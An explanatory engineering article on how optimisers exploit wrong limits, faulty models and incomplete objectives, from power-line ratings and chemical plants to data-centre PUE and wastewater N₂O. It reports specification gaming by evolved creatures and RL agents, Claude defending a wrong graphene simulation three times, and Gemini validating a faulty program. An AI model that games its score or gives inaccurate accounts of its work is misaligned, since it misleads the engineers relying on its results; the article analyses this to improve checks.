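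Current heats a power line at a rate of I²R, where I is the current and R is the line's electrical resistance. The line's rating is the current that brings it to its maximum operating temperature. If we ignore heating by the sun and assume that all heat loss is proportional to the gap between line and air temperatures, the permitted current is proportional to the square root of that gap. Suppose a line may reach 75 °C and its fixed rating assumes air at 40 °C, a gap of 35 °C. On a 10 °C day the gap is 65 °C, so the line can carry √(65/35), or 1.36, times its fixed rating. On a 45 °C day it can carry only 0.93 times its fixed rating, so operating at the fixed rating is unsafe.

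Fixed ratings typically assume hot air, little wind and full sun, according to POWER's *How Nation’s Largest Dynamic Line Rating Deployment Unlocked Nearly 50% More Transmission*. Bhattarai, Gentle and colleagues note in *Transmission Line Ampacity Improvements of AltaLink Wind Plant Overhead Tie-Lines* that the most conservative conditions occur only for short periods.

The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's (FERC) Order 881, *Managing Transmission Line Ratings* (2022), requires ambient-adjusted ratings for transmission service that ends within ten days. Each rating applies for an hour at most, uses an up-to-date forecast of air temperature and leaves out the sun's heat at night. Grid companies have to recalculate it at least hourly. FERC introduced the rule because fixed ratings can restrict flows unnecessarily in cool weather and can create safety problems in hot weather. T&D World's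 *PJM Implements Ambient-Air Adjusted Transmission Line Ratings Under FERC Order 881* reports that PJM, a large US grid operator, has since switched to hourly ratings based on forecasts for 47 regions.

Dynamic ratings go further by including wind, cloud or the measured sag of the line. FERC did not require them. In demonstrations by two utilities, the U.S. Department of Energy (2014) found up to 25% more usable capacity than fixed ratings allowed. One of the two, Oncor in Texas, found that the dynamic rating of most lines exceeds the fixed rating 97–99% of the time (companion case study, U.S. Department of Energy, 2014). For the remaining 1–3%, or about 90 to 260 hours a year, the fixed rating offers no margin and may be too high.

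The largest headline gain was at the utility Great River Energy, where sensors showed that one line could carry 211 megavolt-amperes (MVA) instead of 142, an increase of nearly 49%. But other equipment on the circuit could take only 173 MVA, according to T&D World's *One Year Later*, so the usable gain was 31 MVA, or 22%. An optimiser given only the line's new rating would have proposed overloading that equipment. Protective relays, which disconnect a line when they detect a fault, may also need adjusting. Burns & McDonnell's *FERC Order 881 Sets New Standard for Transparency and Transmission Asset Utilization* explains that FERC later told grid companies to consider relay settings when a rating rises.

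Recalculating a line's rating for the weather doesn't relax any safety limit. EPRI's *Dynamic Line Rating* (2024) notes that codes set a minimum clearance between a line and the ground to prevent electricity from arcing to trees or vehicles. That clearance and the line's maximum temperature stay the same, and only the current that corresponds to them changes. If an operator instead waived the rating on a cold day, someone would have to remember to restore it when the weather warmed. A recalculated rating falls automatically, and on the hottest days it is lower than the old fixed value.

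The same approach works in a chemical plant. If a strategy fails a flooding limit calculated at a different pressure, the engineer should recalculate the limit for the proposed pressure. If the strategy exceeds a vessel's design pressure, the responsible engineers may be able to justify a higher one from the vessel's drawings and measured wall thickness, but the strategy fails until they do, however large its predicted gain.

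Some ratings also depend on how long the load lasts. FERC quotes an industry definition of a normal rating as a load that equipment can carry through daily cycles without shortening its life. An emergency rating is higher but applies only for a stated period. An optimiser that treated it as a permanent limit would use the extra capacity every day and damage the equipment.

### Limits written by the proposer

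Checking a setting against a limit is reliable only if the limit is correct. In Zeng and colleagues' benzene study, a language model generated most of the limits, as averages over five trials, and a separate agent rejected any proposed setting that fell outside them.

When the objective was benzene yield, the agents finished in 26 iterations, compared with 81 for IPOPT, the gradient-based solver. Their yield was 5% higher than IPOPT's but 6% lower than the grid search's. Three of the agents' four settings were within 1 K of an upper limit that the model had generated.

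| Setting | Ceilings in the five trials (K) | Average ceiling (K) | Agents' choice (K) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heater outlet | 950–1,023 | 975.2 | 975.0 |
| First separator | 330–420 | 369.6 | 369.5 |
| Second separator | 340–413 | 366.6 | 366.0 |

An optimiser often ends up at a limit, so any error in the limit carries over into the strategy. The model's heater temperature limits were inconsistent with its own overview of the process, which puts the limit for common furnace tubes at about 1,000 K. One of the five trials allowed 1,023 K.

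A human supplied the limit on the fourth setting, the pressure drop into the second separator, but the model misstated it. The prompt listed 240 kPa as the largest drop the vessel allowed and, separately, 250 kPa as the upper bound for the model's answers. The overview gives 250 kPa as the vessel's mechanical limit. The agents chose 180 kPa, so the mistake did not affect this result.

The first separator's upper temperature limit mattered more. The plant receives 0.30 moles of toluene per second, or 9.46 million moles a year, and each molecule of toluene can make only one of benzene. The agents' reported yield is 16.44 million moles, so at least 42% of it must be repeat counting. Zeng and colleagues measure the benzene flow at the reactor, including benzene that has already passed through it. The first separator sends 80% of its vapour back to the reactor, and the other 20% leaves the plant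 as purge. A warmer separator leaves more benzene in the vapour, which increases the repeat counting and may reduce the benzene available for sale. All three optimisation methods ran this separator at or just below its limit. If the model had set that limit at 330 K or 420 K, as it did in individual trials, the "best" yield would probably have been quite different.

Zeng and colleagues describe the variation between trials as a sign of robustness and note that the average heater range is close to industrial practice. They found no comparable figures for the separators. Averaging reduces random scatter but not an error that all five answers share. The industrial range describes common practice at other plants, but this heater's limit depends on the alloy, thickness and age of its tubes.

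A check is useful only if it can fail when the proposal is wrong. If a model wrongly sets the limit for furnace tubes at 1,023 K and then proposes temperatures up to that limit, every proposal will pass. Having a separate agent compare the numbers doesn't help, because the error is in the limit itself. Limits from a language model can still be useful for choosing where to start a search when no better limits are available, which was the study's purpose, but they should not be used to approve the result.

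Limits can be independent even when the equipment's owner sets them. Under FERC's rule, the companies that own power lines rate them, but they must follow a written method and share it with grid operators and market monitors, who can question the result. In a chemical plant, the equivalent is a list of limits that the optimiser can read but not edit, with each entry citing a vessel drawing, a relief calculation or a pump manufacturer's curve.

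Zeng and colleagues also tried having the model retrieve limits from documents, but it had trouble producing a complete set, so they relied on what it had learned in training. That was practical for a search, but the incomplete set would have been more useful for a check, because its gaps show which limits someone still has to look up.

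## Strategies that work only in a faulty model

A search for the highest score can lead to the settings where the model is most wrong. First-principles checks work best against these model artefacts, because the faulty model has often created energy or material from nothing, and an energy or mass balance then fails to close.

Suppose a reactor's yield peaks at 80% at 170 °C and falls off on both sides. The plant has only ever run between 150 and 160 °C, where the yield climbs from 60% to 75%. A straight-line model drawn between those two points is accurate to within about 1.3 percentage points over that range. But an optimiser that uses this model and may go up to 180 °C will choose 180 °C, where the model predicts a yield of 105% and the real yield is 75%. The model overestimates the yield more at 180 °C than at any other temperature the optimiser could have chosen.

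A mass balance immediately rules out a predicted yield of 105%. If the upper temperature limit were 176 °C, the fitted line would predict a yield of 99%, which would pass the mass balance even though the real yield would be 78%. Underestimates rarely come to light, because an optimiser avoids settings where the model's predictions are too low.

### Free energy in simulated creatures

The best-known examples come from evolutionary algorithms, which copy and mutate designs and keep the ones that score best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers in the field. In one, Karl Sims was evolving virtual swimming creatures made of connected blocks. His simulator calculated motion with Euler's method, which is simple but inaccurate for fast movements. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly,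 and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

A body part that swings like a mass on a spring shows where the energy came from. Its position is x, its velocity is v and its acceleration is −ω²x, where a larger ω means a faster swing. Euler's method divides time into steps of length h and treats velocity and acceleration as constant during each step:

x_new = x + hv

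v_new = v − hω²x

The energy per unit mass is E = ½(v² + ω²x²). When the new values go into this formula, the terms that contain xv cancel, which leaves:

E_new = (1 + ω²h²) × E

The true energy is constant, but the calculated energy grows at every step. If ωh is 0.1, each step adds 1%, so after 100 steps (about one and a half swings) the calculated energy is 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 times its starting value. For a part that swings twice as fast, each step adds 4%, and the same 100 steps multiply its energy by about 50. Quick twitches therefore gained the most calculated energy.

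An energy audit of a swimmer would compare the change in its energy with the work its joints did minus the energy it lost to the water. The oscillator exchanges no energy with anything, so its entire energy gain is residual, and after 100 steps that is 1.7 times the energy it started with. The audit has to cover the whole run, because a step-by-step check with a 2% tolerance would pass all 100 steps.

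Another test is to repeat the run with a smaller time step. Halving h reduces the gain over the same period from 2.7 to about 1.6, whereas the gain from a real source of energy would not change. An engineer can run this test without knowing where the error is.

Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with simulated soft robots. To save computing time, their simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Robots evolved to have only a few cells, and their lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps without the simulator detecting a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back out, which made the robots vibrate quickly across the ground. Real ground resists a foot as it pushes in and can return no more energy than it absorbed. Adding up the work the ground did on the robot would have revealed the error.

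A hand calculation is sometimes enough to show that a strategy works only in a faulty model. Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They produced forces too large for the computer to store, which the simulator recorded as zero, so the aircraft seemed to stop without any strain. A 20-tonne aircraft landing at 70 metres per second carries 49 MJ of kinetic energy. However the software applies the brakes, stopping the aircraft within 100 metres takes an average force of 490 kilonewtons.

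Fixing one error in a model may just expose another. When William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon, their search algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the next search produced a result that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the stories show that such artefacts occur but not how often.

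### Surrogates outside their training data

In process engineering, the model is usually a surrogate with many inputs rather than a straight line through two temperatures. *PL-KKT-hPINN* (2026), a paper on neural networks with built-in balances, warns that an optimiser may search regions with few training samples, so a low training error doesn't guarantee a feasible or optimal result. *A Simulation-Driven Digital Workflow Integrating Bayesian Optimization for Early-Stage Process Design* (2026) found that, among surrogates for a methyl acetate process, those based on decision trees became noticeably less accurate outside their training conditions.

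In *Deep Learning-Accelerated Surrogate Optimization for High-Dimensional Well Control in Stress-Sensitive Reservoirs*, Valiyev, Cornelio and Jafarpour (2026) measured how a neural network's error changed during optimisation. They wanted to choose about 20 successive pressures at the bottom of an oil well. Low pressure draws oil out faster but also makes the rock less permeable, which reduces later production. Each run of the full simulator took 5 to 18 minutes, so they trained the network to predict the total oil produced and optimised its prediction instead.

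| Training data | Error at the starting pressures | Error at the optimised pressures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steady declines with random noise | 1–3% | over 5% |
| Pressures that never rise | 2–5% | over 5% |
| Mixture designed to resemble the optimiser's choices | under 2% | under 5% |

With the first two sets of training data, the network was less accurate at the pressures the optimiser chose than at those it started from. The table gives only the size of the errors, not whether they made the chosen pressures look better than they were. The network's largest differences from the full simulator were mostly at pressures near or beyond the edge of the training data.

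Valiyev and colleagues run each optimised strategy through the full simulator before accepting it. This takes minutes, whereas optimising with the full simulator throughout takes one to two days. *HFORD* (2026), a paper on designing microchip components, shows why the extra run is useful. It calls a design an "optimization illusion" if it scores almost perfectly on the surrogate but badly in the real solver, even though the surrogate was accurate on test data.

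Engineers can restrict the search to settings close to the training data, as *Optimization with Trained Machine Learning Models Embedded* (2022) suggests. Some surrogates estimate their uncertainty, but this helps only if the optimiser uses the estimate. *A Tutorial Review of Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes molecular structure searches that do not account for a large uncertainty and converge on a minimum that does not exist.

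A strict rule that keeps the search near past data will exclude many of the strategies that make searching worthwhile, because a surprising strategy is often one that nobody has tried. In the reactor example, the rule would keep the temperature at or below 160 °C and the yield at 75%, and operators would never find the 80% yield available at 170 °C. It is better to use the rule to decide which proposals need a rigorous simulation or a cautious plant trial.

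### Simulations that have not converged

A flowsheet simulator models a whole plant, unit by unit. If the plant recycles material, the simulator has to guess the recycle stream, calculate around the loop and repeat until the calculated stream agrees with the guess. If it reaches its iteration limit first, an optimiser may still be able to read the numbers from the last pass.

Suppose a plant receives 100 tonnes of feed an hour and its reactor converts 8% of whatever enters it. A separator removes the product, 2% of the unreacted material leaves as purge, and the rest returns to the reactor. The plant makes 81.3 tonnes of product an hour. An optimiser proposes conditions that raise the conversion per pass to 10%, which would increase production to 84.7 tonnes, a gain of 4%.

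The simulator starts from the old recycle flow, which is too large for the new conditions. If it stops after ten passes, it reports 90.2 tonnes of product, a gain of 11%, and 16.2 tonnes of purge. These outputs total 106.4 tonnes, but the plant receives only 100, so a reviewer can find the error with a total mass balance, without knowing anything about the solver.

Starting from stored results is normal practice because it saves time. *Context is all you need* (2026), which connects a language-model agent to the simulator Chemasim, explains that a new result replaces the stored starting point only when users explicitly ask for it, so that they don't accidentally get stuck in a non-converged solution.

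A rigorous simulation sometimes fails to converge because no column could operate at the chosen settings. A surrogate returns a prediction anyway, so the engineer loses that warning. *Reusable surrogate models for distillation columns* lists freedom from convergence failures as an advantage of surrogates, which it is for speed.

In older work on reinforcement learning, agents often received very small penalties for impossible designs. In *Synthesis of separation processes with reinforcement learning* (van Kalmthout, Midgley and Franke, 2022), an agent designed distillation columns in the commercial simulator Aspen Plus. In the two main experiments, 23.8% and 35.4% of the simulations converged "with warnings". A warning may be harmless, so these figures don't show how many results were unusable.

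The penalties for impossible designs are more worrying because they are so small. The agent lost €5 million for a condenser that added heat or a reboiler hotter than the steam meant to heat it. The average design earned €384 million a year in one experiment and €457 million in the other, so an agent could violate the second law for little more than 1% of its profit. There is no sign that the agent gained from this, since its best design earned less than a conventional one. But a physically impossible design should fail outright, because a large enough false gain would outweigh any fixed penalty.

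In *Transfer learning for process design with reinforcement learning* (Gao, 2023), a failed simulation ends the design attempt and earns a negative reward. Penalties were still the usual approach at the time. *Deep reinforcement learning for process design* (Gao and Schweidtmann, 2023) reviewed 17 studies and found that standard methods could not enforce constraints and had to include them as penalties. Eleven of those studies used shortcut models, which are faster than rigorous simulators but can be inaccurate.

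Language-model agents can make the same mistake in their own reasoning. Experts who read agents' logs for *SimulCost* (2026), a benchmark of physics simulations, found that some agents treated convergence as the only sign of success and ignored physical anomalies.

Few published cases from 2025 or 2026 show an optimiser exploiting an error in a process model. The well-control study comes close, though its errors were only a few per cent. Zeng and colleagues' benzene reactor is probably another case. The model fixed the reactor's conversion, so the optimisers ran it as cold as the limits allowed. A clearer case comes from materials science. In *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026), a policy earned high scores by proposing single-element crystals, which were not better materials, until the researchers penalised such proposals.

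The lack of published cases is only weak evidence that the problem is rare. Lehman and colleagues observe that researchers usually treat such results as bugs, fix them and leave them out of their papers. Companies have even less reason to report such results.

### Closed balances with the wrong rates

A model can conserve mass and energy exactly and still be badly wrong. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes a researcher with no experience of graphene growth who used GPT and Claude models to build a simulation of it. In this process, methane flows through a hot tube and leaves carbon on a copper foil, ideally as a layer one atom thick.

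A methane balance revealed one of the errors. The gas's density falls to about a quarter of its initial value as it heats up, but the equation for methane transport left out density. In one version, methane fell to about 27% of its inlet value, which looked like consumption by the reaction. With the reaction switched off, the amounts of methane entering and leaving the tube should be equal, but in the faulty model they weren't. After the correction, they differed by less than 0.01%.

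Another error, an inverted formula for gas density, made the simulated reaction much too fast, and graphene covered 98.5% of the foil within half a second. The simulation still converged, and its mass balance closed almost to the limit of the computer's precision because every carbon atom that left the gas arrived on the foil. No balance could detect the error, since a balance doesn't depend on how quickly the carbon is transferred.

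Chiang and He put the expected timescale at around 100 seconds, so the faulty model is about 200 times too fast. The rate constants they give for the corrected model imply a timescale of nearly half an hour, so the error may be larger. No optimiser was involved, but one searching the faulty model for the shortest growth time could have proposed stopping growth after half a second, when less than 1% of a real foil would be covered.

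Even a physical upper limit on the rate would not have exposed the error. At the methane pressure in this reactor, enough molecules hit the foil to supply a complete layer in about 4 milliseconds, so half a second is possible in principle. Only measured reaction rates show that the half-second figure is wrong. When the researcher questioned the result, Claude defended it three times with plausible arguments about reaction and transport rates. A manual audit eventually found the errors.

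A model with the wrong material properties can still satisfy conservation laws. If a simulator underestimates the heat needed to vaporise a liquid by 10%, it will underestimate the duties of the reboiler and the condenser, but the column's energy balance will still close. In the oil-well study, a model that leaves out the rock's loss of permeability can account for every barrel of oil and still lead to a strategy that lowers the pressure too aggressively.

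### Auditing the proposal or building in the laws

Engineers can check a finished proposal against physical laws, as in the examples above, or build those laws into the model so that its predictions always satisfy them.

An audit has to be independent of the model it tests. *Solver to System* (2026) describes how Google's Gemini 3.7 assessed a wave simulation program containing a spurious force that violated conservation laws. Gemini ran a numerical test, found that the values matched its expectations and declared the program valid, but the faulty program had itself produced the behaviour that Gemini was testing. In *AutoMOOSE* (2026), one agent checks that a simulation ran properly and another tests the result against physical laws.

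The simplest way to build in a law is to penalise violations during training. The network minimises its prediction error plus a multiple of the squared residual, which reduces violations but does not eliminate them. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) points out that the remaining violations are a particular problem when engineers connect surrogates for several units. In the recycle example, a reactor surrogate that created 1% too much unreacted material would raise the flow around the loop by about 8%.

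A hard constraint eliminates the violation by adjusting each prediction until the balances close. *Picard-KKT-hPINN* (2025) does this for the atom and energy balances of a methanol reactor. When training data were scarce, the constrained network was also more accurate than an ordinary one.

The adjustment resembles data reconciliation, applied to predictions instead of meter readings, and it has a similar weakness. Suppose a column receives 100 tonnes of feed an hour, and its surrogate predicts 66 tonnes of top product and 28 of bottom product, 6 tonnes short of the feed. The true flows are 62 and 38. If the adjustment divides the missing 6 tonnes equally, the predictions become 69 and 31. The balance now closes, but the error in the top product has grown from 4 tonnes to 7. An auditor who sees only the adjusted figures also can't see the 6-tonne shortfall, which was the best evidence that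 the surrogate was unreliable at those settings. The model should therefore report the size of each adjustment, and a large one should count as a failed check.

Built-in balances also don't stop an optimiser from choosing settings where the model is wrong. If the straight-line reactor model could not predict a yield above 100%, the optimiser would still choose a temperature between 177 and 180 °C. The predicted yield would be 100% instead of 105%, so it would pass a mass balance check.

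| Error in the model | Audit of the finished proposal | Balances built into the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Creates material or energy | Caught if the residual exceeds the tolerance | Prevented, but the prediction may still be wrong |
| Leaves out a real stream | Caught if the auditor lists the streams independently | Not caught, because the built-in balance omits it too |
| Uses a wrong reaction rate or property | Caught only by comparison with separate measurements | Not caught |

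## Strategies that satisfy every balance and defeat the purpose

An optimiser can satisfy every balance and still defeat the purpose, for example by making less product to save steam. This happens when the objective leaves out something the owner cares about and the optimiser sacrifices it for a better score. It can happen even when the model is accurate.

### Cooling a building with no chillers

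A chiller is a refrigeration machine that cools the water circulating through a building. Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simulated cooling plant that DeepMind built for training agents, along with a set of practice tasks. In the easiest task, the agent chooses only how many chillers to run. Its reward is

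r = 1 / (W/α + 1)

where W is the power the plant uses and α is a scale constant, about 1,000 kW for industrial chillers. The reward reaches its maximum of 1 when the power is zero. The task has no temperature limit, so the best policy is to run no chillers. Agents that could choose between zero and one chiller learned this in about 100 training steps. The designers knew the answer in advance and included the task as a trivial first exercise.

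Suppose the people and equipment in a building give off 1,000 kW of heat. The building loses 20 kW through its walls for each degree it is warmer than the outdoor air, which is at 20 °C, and the chillers remove 5 kW of heat per kilowatt of electricity. Once the indoor temperature T settles, the energy balance is:

1,000 = 5W + 20(T − 20)

| Chiller power (kW) | Heat removed by chillers (kW) | Heat lost through walls (kW) | Indoor temperature (°C) | Reward |
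| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 180 | 900 | 100 | 25 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 500 | 500 | 45 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 70 | 1.00 |

Energy is conserved in every row. Nobody could work at 70 °C, but nothing in the balance or the reward reflects that.

In the harder tasks, the result depends on how the designers repair the objective. If the agent must run one or two chillers but has no temperature limit, the best policy is always to run one. Banning zero chillers therefore just moves the agent to the smallest number still allowed. When the designers also limit the temperature of the chilled water, the best policy runs one or two, depending on the weather. The temperature limit works better than the ban because it describes what the chillers are for. It also makes the task harder, and only one of the three learning algorithms tested found the best policy.

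### The degrees-of-freedom argument

The same problem can arise in a plant with hundreds of variables. The argument has five steps:

1. The outcome of a strategy is a list of n numbers, such as flows, temperatures and power use. In the building, the unknowns are the electricity used, the heat the chillers remove and the indoor temperature, so n is 3.
2. Balances and other physical relations supply m independent equations. The building has two, the energy balance and the chillers' performance. In general, n − m directions remain in which the outcome can change while every equation still holds. The building has one.
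3. Physics does not rank the outcomes along those directions. The second law and equipment ratings exclude some of them, but say nothing about which of the rest is best.
4. The objective does the ranking. If it omits something or prices it wrongly, it can rank a worse outcome above a better one.
5. The optimiser looks for the highest-ranked outcome. Every physically possible route to it satisfies the equations, so the residual is zero at the end, just as it was at the start.

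Simulation software depends on the same freedom. AVEVA's *Change the independent status of a variable in an Optimization Set* states that a simulation with more calculated variables than equations has infinitely many solutions, and that the optimiser chooses the "best" one.

For linear balances Ax = 0, the argument takes two lines of algebra. Let the columns of a matrix N be the free directions, so that AN = 0. Starting from an outcome x₀ that satisfies the balances, the optimiser can reach any x₀ + Nz, and

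A(x₀ + Nz) = Ax₀ = 0

The residual doesn't depend on z, so even a tolerance of zero would not rule out these strategies. The same algebra explains why some meter errors don't show up in the balances. If J is the objective and V is the plant's real value, a small step in z in the direction that raises J fastest changes V in proportion to (Nᵀ∇V)·(Nᵀ∇J). When this product is negative, the step raises J but lowers V.

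The fourth step most needs questioning, because an error in the objective might do little harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a model in which several desirable things draw on a shared budget and the objective rewards only some of them. The paper proves that if the optimisation settles at a final state, everything the objective omits ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted item were any higher, the optimiser could reduce it slightly and use the freed budget to raise its score.

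One of the paper's examples has four desirable quantities, none of which can go below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If the objective counts all four, the best total is 20, with each at 5. If it counts only three, the total drops to 17.3, and with only two it drops to 14.1. Adding a term to the objective therefore raises the total, but any quantity still left out falls to zero.

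The theorem applies to quantities that use the same limited resource, which in a plant might be steam, time or equipment capacity. It doesn't apply to repairing a steam leak, which saves energy without taking resources from anything else. An omitted quantity can also fall to its minimum without harm if the plant can tolerate that minimum. To find dangerous omissions, a reviewer should therefore start with whatever uses the same resources as the quantity being scored.

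### Power usage effectiveness

Data centres often report their power usage effectiveness, or PUE. *xPUE* (2025) gives the standard definition:

PUE = total energy / computing energy = 1 + non-computing energy / computing energy

Most of the non-computing energy goes to cooling and power distribution. Fans inside the servers count as computing load because they are part of the computing equipment.

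Suppose an optimiser lets warmer air into the servers. The building's cooling system uses less power, but the server fans have to run faster. A fan's power rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so a fan running 44% faster uses about three times the power.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Processors, memory and other useful components (kW) | 950 | 950 |
| Server fans (kW) | 50 | 150 |
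| Cooling and other overhead (kW) | 300 | 220 |
| **Total (kW)** | **1,300** | **1,320** |
| PUE | 1.30 | 1.20 |

The site uses 20 kW more electricity to do the same computing, but its PUE improves from 1.30 to 1.20 because 100 kW more is now counted as computing load. All the electricity is still accounted for.

These figures are hypothetical, but measurements on liquid-cooled servers make an effect of this size plausible. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) uses data from a server that trained a machine-learning model with coolant at 24, 39 and 47 °C. The server's power rose by about 0.28% per degree. If a whole data centre behaved like this, warming the coolant from 25 to 45 °C would raise 1,000 kW of computing load to 1,055 kW. Total power would then rise from 1,300 to 1,319 kW even if PUE fell from 1.30 to 1.25. To save any energy, the operator would have to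 get PUE below 1.23. The slope comes from three temperatures on one server, so an operator should measure it on the site's own equipment.

PUE can also penalise a real improvement. *Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Dynamic Management of Computing and Cooling Energy* (2023) points out that PUE gets worse when servers use less power and cooling stays the same. If better software cut the computing load from 1,000 to 900 kW with 300 kW of overhead, total power would fall by 100 kW but PUE would rise from 1.30 to 1.33. An optimiser scored on PUE would score better by leaving idle servers on. The paper also says PUE works well for cooling improvements, but this is true only if the cooling change doesn't affect the servers' power.

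Moving the boundary inside the server fixes this. *How Can Datacenters Join the Smart Grid to Address the Climate Crisis?* (2021) describes total-power usage effectiveness (TUE), which also counts cooling and power losses inside the computing equipment. In the example, TUE is total power divided by the 950 kW that reaches useful components, and it rises from 1.37 to 1.39, correctly showing that the site got worse.

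TUE still does not measure whether the computing is useful. Idle servers can improve it just as they improve PUE, because their processors and memory also draw power. TUE also leaves out the water that evaporates in cooling towers. For a single site, comparing total power and water use for the same computing work is simpler than using either ratio.

### Nitrous oxide from wastewater treatment

In many wastewater plants, bacteria use oxygen to turn ammonium into nitrite and then nitrate, and other bacteria turn the nitrate into nitrogen gas without oxygen. Blowers supply the oxygen and use a lot of electricity. An optimiser that minimises only electricity cost will therefore lower the oxygen setpoint. Some of the nitrogen may then escape as nitrous oxide (N₂O), a greenhouse gas that causes roughly 300 times as much warming as the same mass of carbon dioxide.

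*Balancing effluent quality, economic cost and greenhouse gas emissions* (Flores-Alsina, Arnell and colleagues, 2014) simulated a plant that treats about 20,600 cubic metres of wastewater a day, comparing the usual oxygen setpoint of 2 grams per cubic metre with setpoints of 1 and 3. Lowering the setpoint to 1 reduced electricity use and operating costs but raised total greenhouse emissions, because nitrite built up and the bacteria made more N₂O. Raising it to 3 increased electricity use but reduced total emissions.

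An objective that counts emissions only through the electricity bill misses most of them. Off-site emissions, which include those from power stations, made up about 22% of the simulated total at the usual setpoint and 15% at the lower one.

Suppose the lower setpoint saves 1,000 kWh a day. Flores-Alsina and colleagues assume that each kilowatt-hour from a coal plant releases 0.94 kg of carbon dioxide, so the saving avoids 940 kg. Emitting an extra 3.2 kg of N₂O would cancel that reduction. With their figure for average European electricity, 1.6 kg would be enough, so the same strategy looks worse on a cleaner grid.

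A nitrogen balance would not reveal this, because it closes whether the nitrogen leaves as N₂O or as harmless nitrogen gas. The 3.2 kg of N₂O also contains only 2 kg of nitrogen, less than 0.2% of the 1,140 kg the plant receives each day, which is well within ordinary measurement error.

To expose the problem, the operator has to measure N₂O in the gas leaving the tanks and set a price or limit on it. The study counts much more than electricity use, but it still leaves out N₂O carried away in the treated water, methane released at the inlet, and leaks from the digester, where bacteria break down sludge. It also omits N₂O and methane from sludge after disposal, which Flores-Alsina and colleagues say might be up to 40% of total emissions. A water-quality limit might have ruled out the low-oxygen strategy anyway, because the simulated plant also discharged more ammonium.

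The results depend on N₂O models that were still being validated against full-scale plants. The book chapter *Benchmarking strategies to control GHG production and emissions* repeats the warning, but it uses an extension of the same benchmark, so it adds little independent support. The measurements in *Successful year-round mainstream partial nitritation anammox* are more useful. When experimenters cut the airflow to a reactor from 30.5 to 13.2 cubic metres an hour, N₂O emissions rose from 5% to 17.1% of the ammonium consumed. The total amount of N₂O may have risen by a smaller factor, because a reactor with less air may also consume less ammonium.

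Lowering oxygen can either raise or reduce N₂O emissions. In anammox treatment, the reactor stops the oxidation of ammonium at nitrite, so that anammox bacteria can later combine ammonium and nitrite into nitrogen gas. *Nitrous Oxide Emission from Full-Scale Anammox-Driven Wastewater Treatment Systems*, a review of plants that use these bacteria, lists lower oxygen among the ways to reduce N₂O. It also reports that a conventional plant cut one source of N₂O by 35% by controlling oxygen. A reviewer therefore can't judge a lower oxygen setpoint from general principles alone and has to measure N₂O at the plant in question.

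Adding N₂O to the objective is not enough if the model predicts it badly. In *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins*, Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic (2026) tested 27 low-oxygen strategies in a detailed benchmark simulation. The ten that stayed within the N₂O limit saved a median of 2.4% of aeration energy, while the 17 that exceeded it saved up to 7.0%. A faster model, trained to predict the plant's behaviour, wrongly classified 15 of those 17 as within the limit. In one case it predicted a peak 8% below the limit, but the peak in the detailed simulation was 29% above it. An optimiser using the faster model would have favoured the strategies with the largest savings, many of which exceeded the limit.

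Simethy and colleagues try to catch such errors by splitting each prediction at the times when the aeration changes, running the pieces separately and comparing the result with the original prediction. If only one version stays within the limit, they reject the strategy. Over repeated runs, the check stopped 93 of 187 wrong approvals and blocked only 16 of 653 correct ones. When they extended the predictions from 16 time steps to 24, it stopped none of 194 wrong approvals.

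### Costs that arrive after the scoring period

An optimiser has no incentive to avoid problems that appear after scoring ends. Suppose a plant ships 10,000 tonnes of product a month and needs 2 GJ of steam to make each tonne. If it ships 500 tonnes from storage, it needs to make only 9,500 that month, and its steam use per tonne shipped falls by 5%. The mass balance closes because it includes the drop in stored product. But the plant hasn't saved any steam, because it will have to make another 500 tonnes later to replace what it took from storage.

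Stored heat works the same way. Agents in DeepMind's cooling benchmark trained on episodes of ten five-minute steps. Suppose a building that gives off 1,000 kW of heat has 100 cubic metres of chilled water in its pipes and tanks. With the chillers off, the water would warm by about 7 °C in 50 minutes. If it could warm by 8 °C before reaching the temperature limit, an agent could keep the chillers off for the whole episode. At 5 kW of cooling per kilowatt of electricity, this would save 167 kWh, but cooling the water down again after the episode would use about as much.

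The remedy is to measure stocks at the start and end of the scoring period and count whatever the strategy used up against its score. Requiring stocks to return to their starting levels is simpler but can reject a sound strategy, such as letting the water warm in the afternoon and cooling it at night. This saves money if electricity is cheaper at night, and it may also save energy because chillers work better in cooler air.

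It is harder to charge for a stock that nobody can measure directly, such as the remaining life of a catalyst. Suppose a catalyst costs €1.2 million and normally lasts 24 months, or €50,000 a month. An optimiser raises the reactor temperature and earns an extra €15,000 a month, but the catalyst now lasts only 12 months and costs €100,000 a month. Over three months, a score that leaves out catalyst wear shows a gain of €45,000, while the plant has lost €105,000.

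Adding a charge for catalyst life exposes the loss only if the estimated life is right. In this example, the strategy pays if the catalyst lasts longer than about 18.5 months, and a three-month trial may not show whether it will. The charge also leaves out other slow damage from the higher temperature, such as corrosion.

### Spare capacity

Spare equipment costs money every day but is useful only when something fails. In Chervonyi and colleagues' simulator, and in the real plant they compared it with, one chiller uses less power than two at low loads. An optimiser that switches off the second chiller at low loads therefore saves energy, but it also removes a running backup.

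Suppose switching off the second chiller saves 40 kW all year, worth €35,000 at €0.10 per kilowatt-hour. The remaining chiller breaks down once a year, and one time in 20 the idle one fails to start. If the overheating then costs €1 million, the expected loss is €50,000 a year, more than the saving. Yet there is a 60% chance that ten years will pass without such a failure, and the strategy would look better in the plant's records with each of those years.

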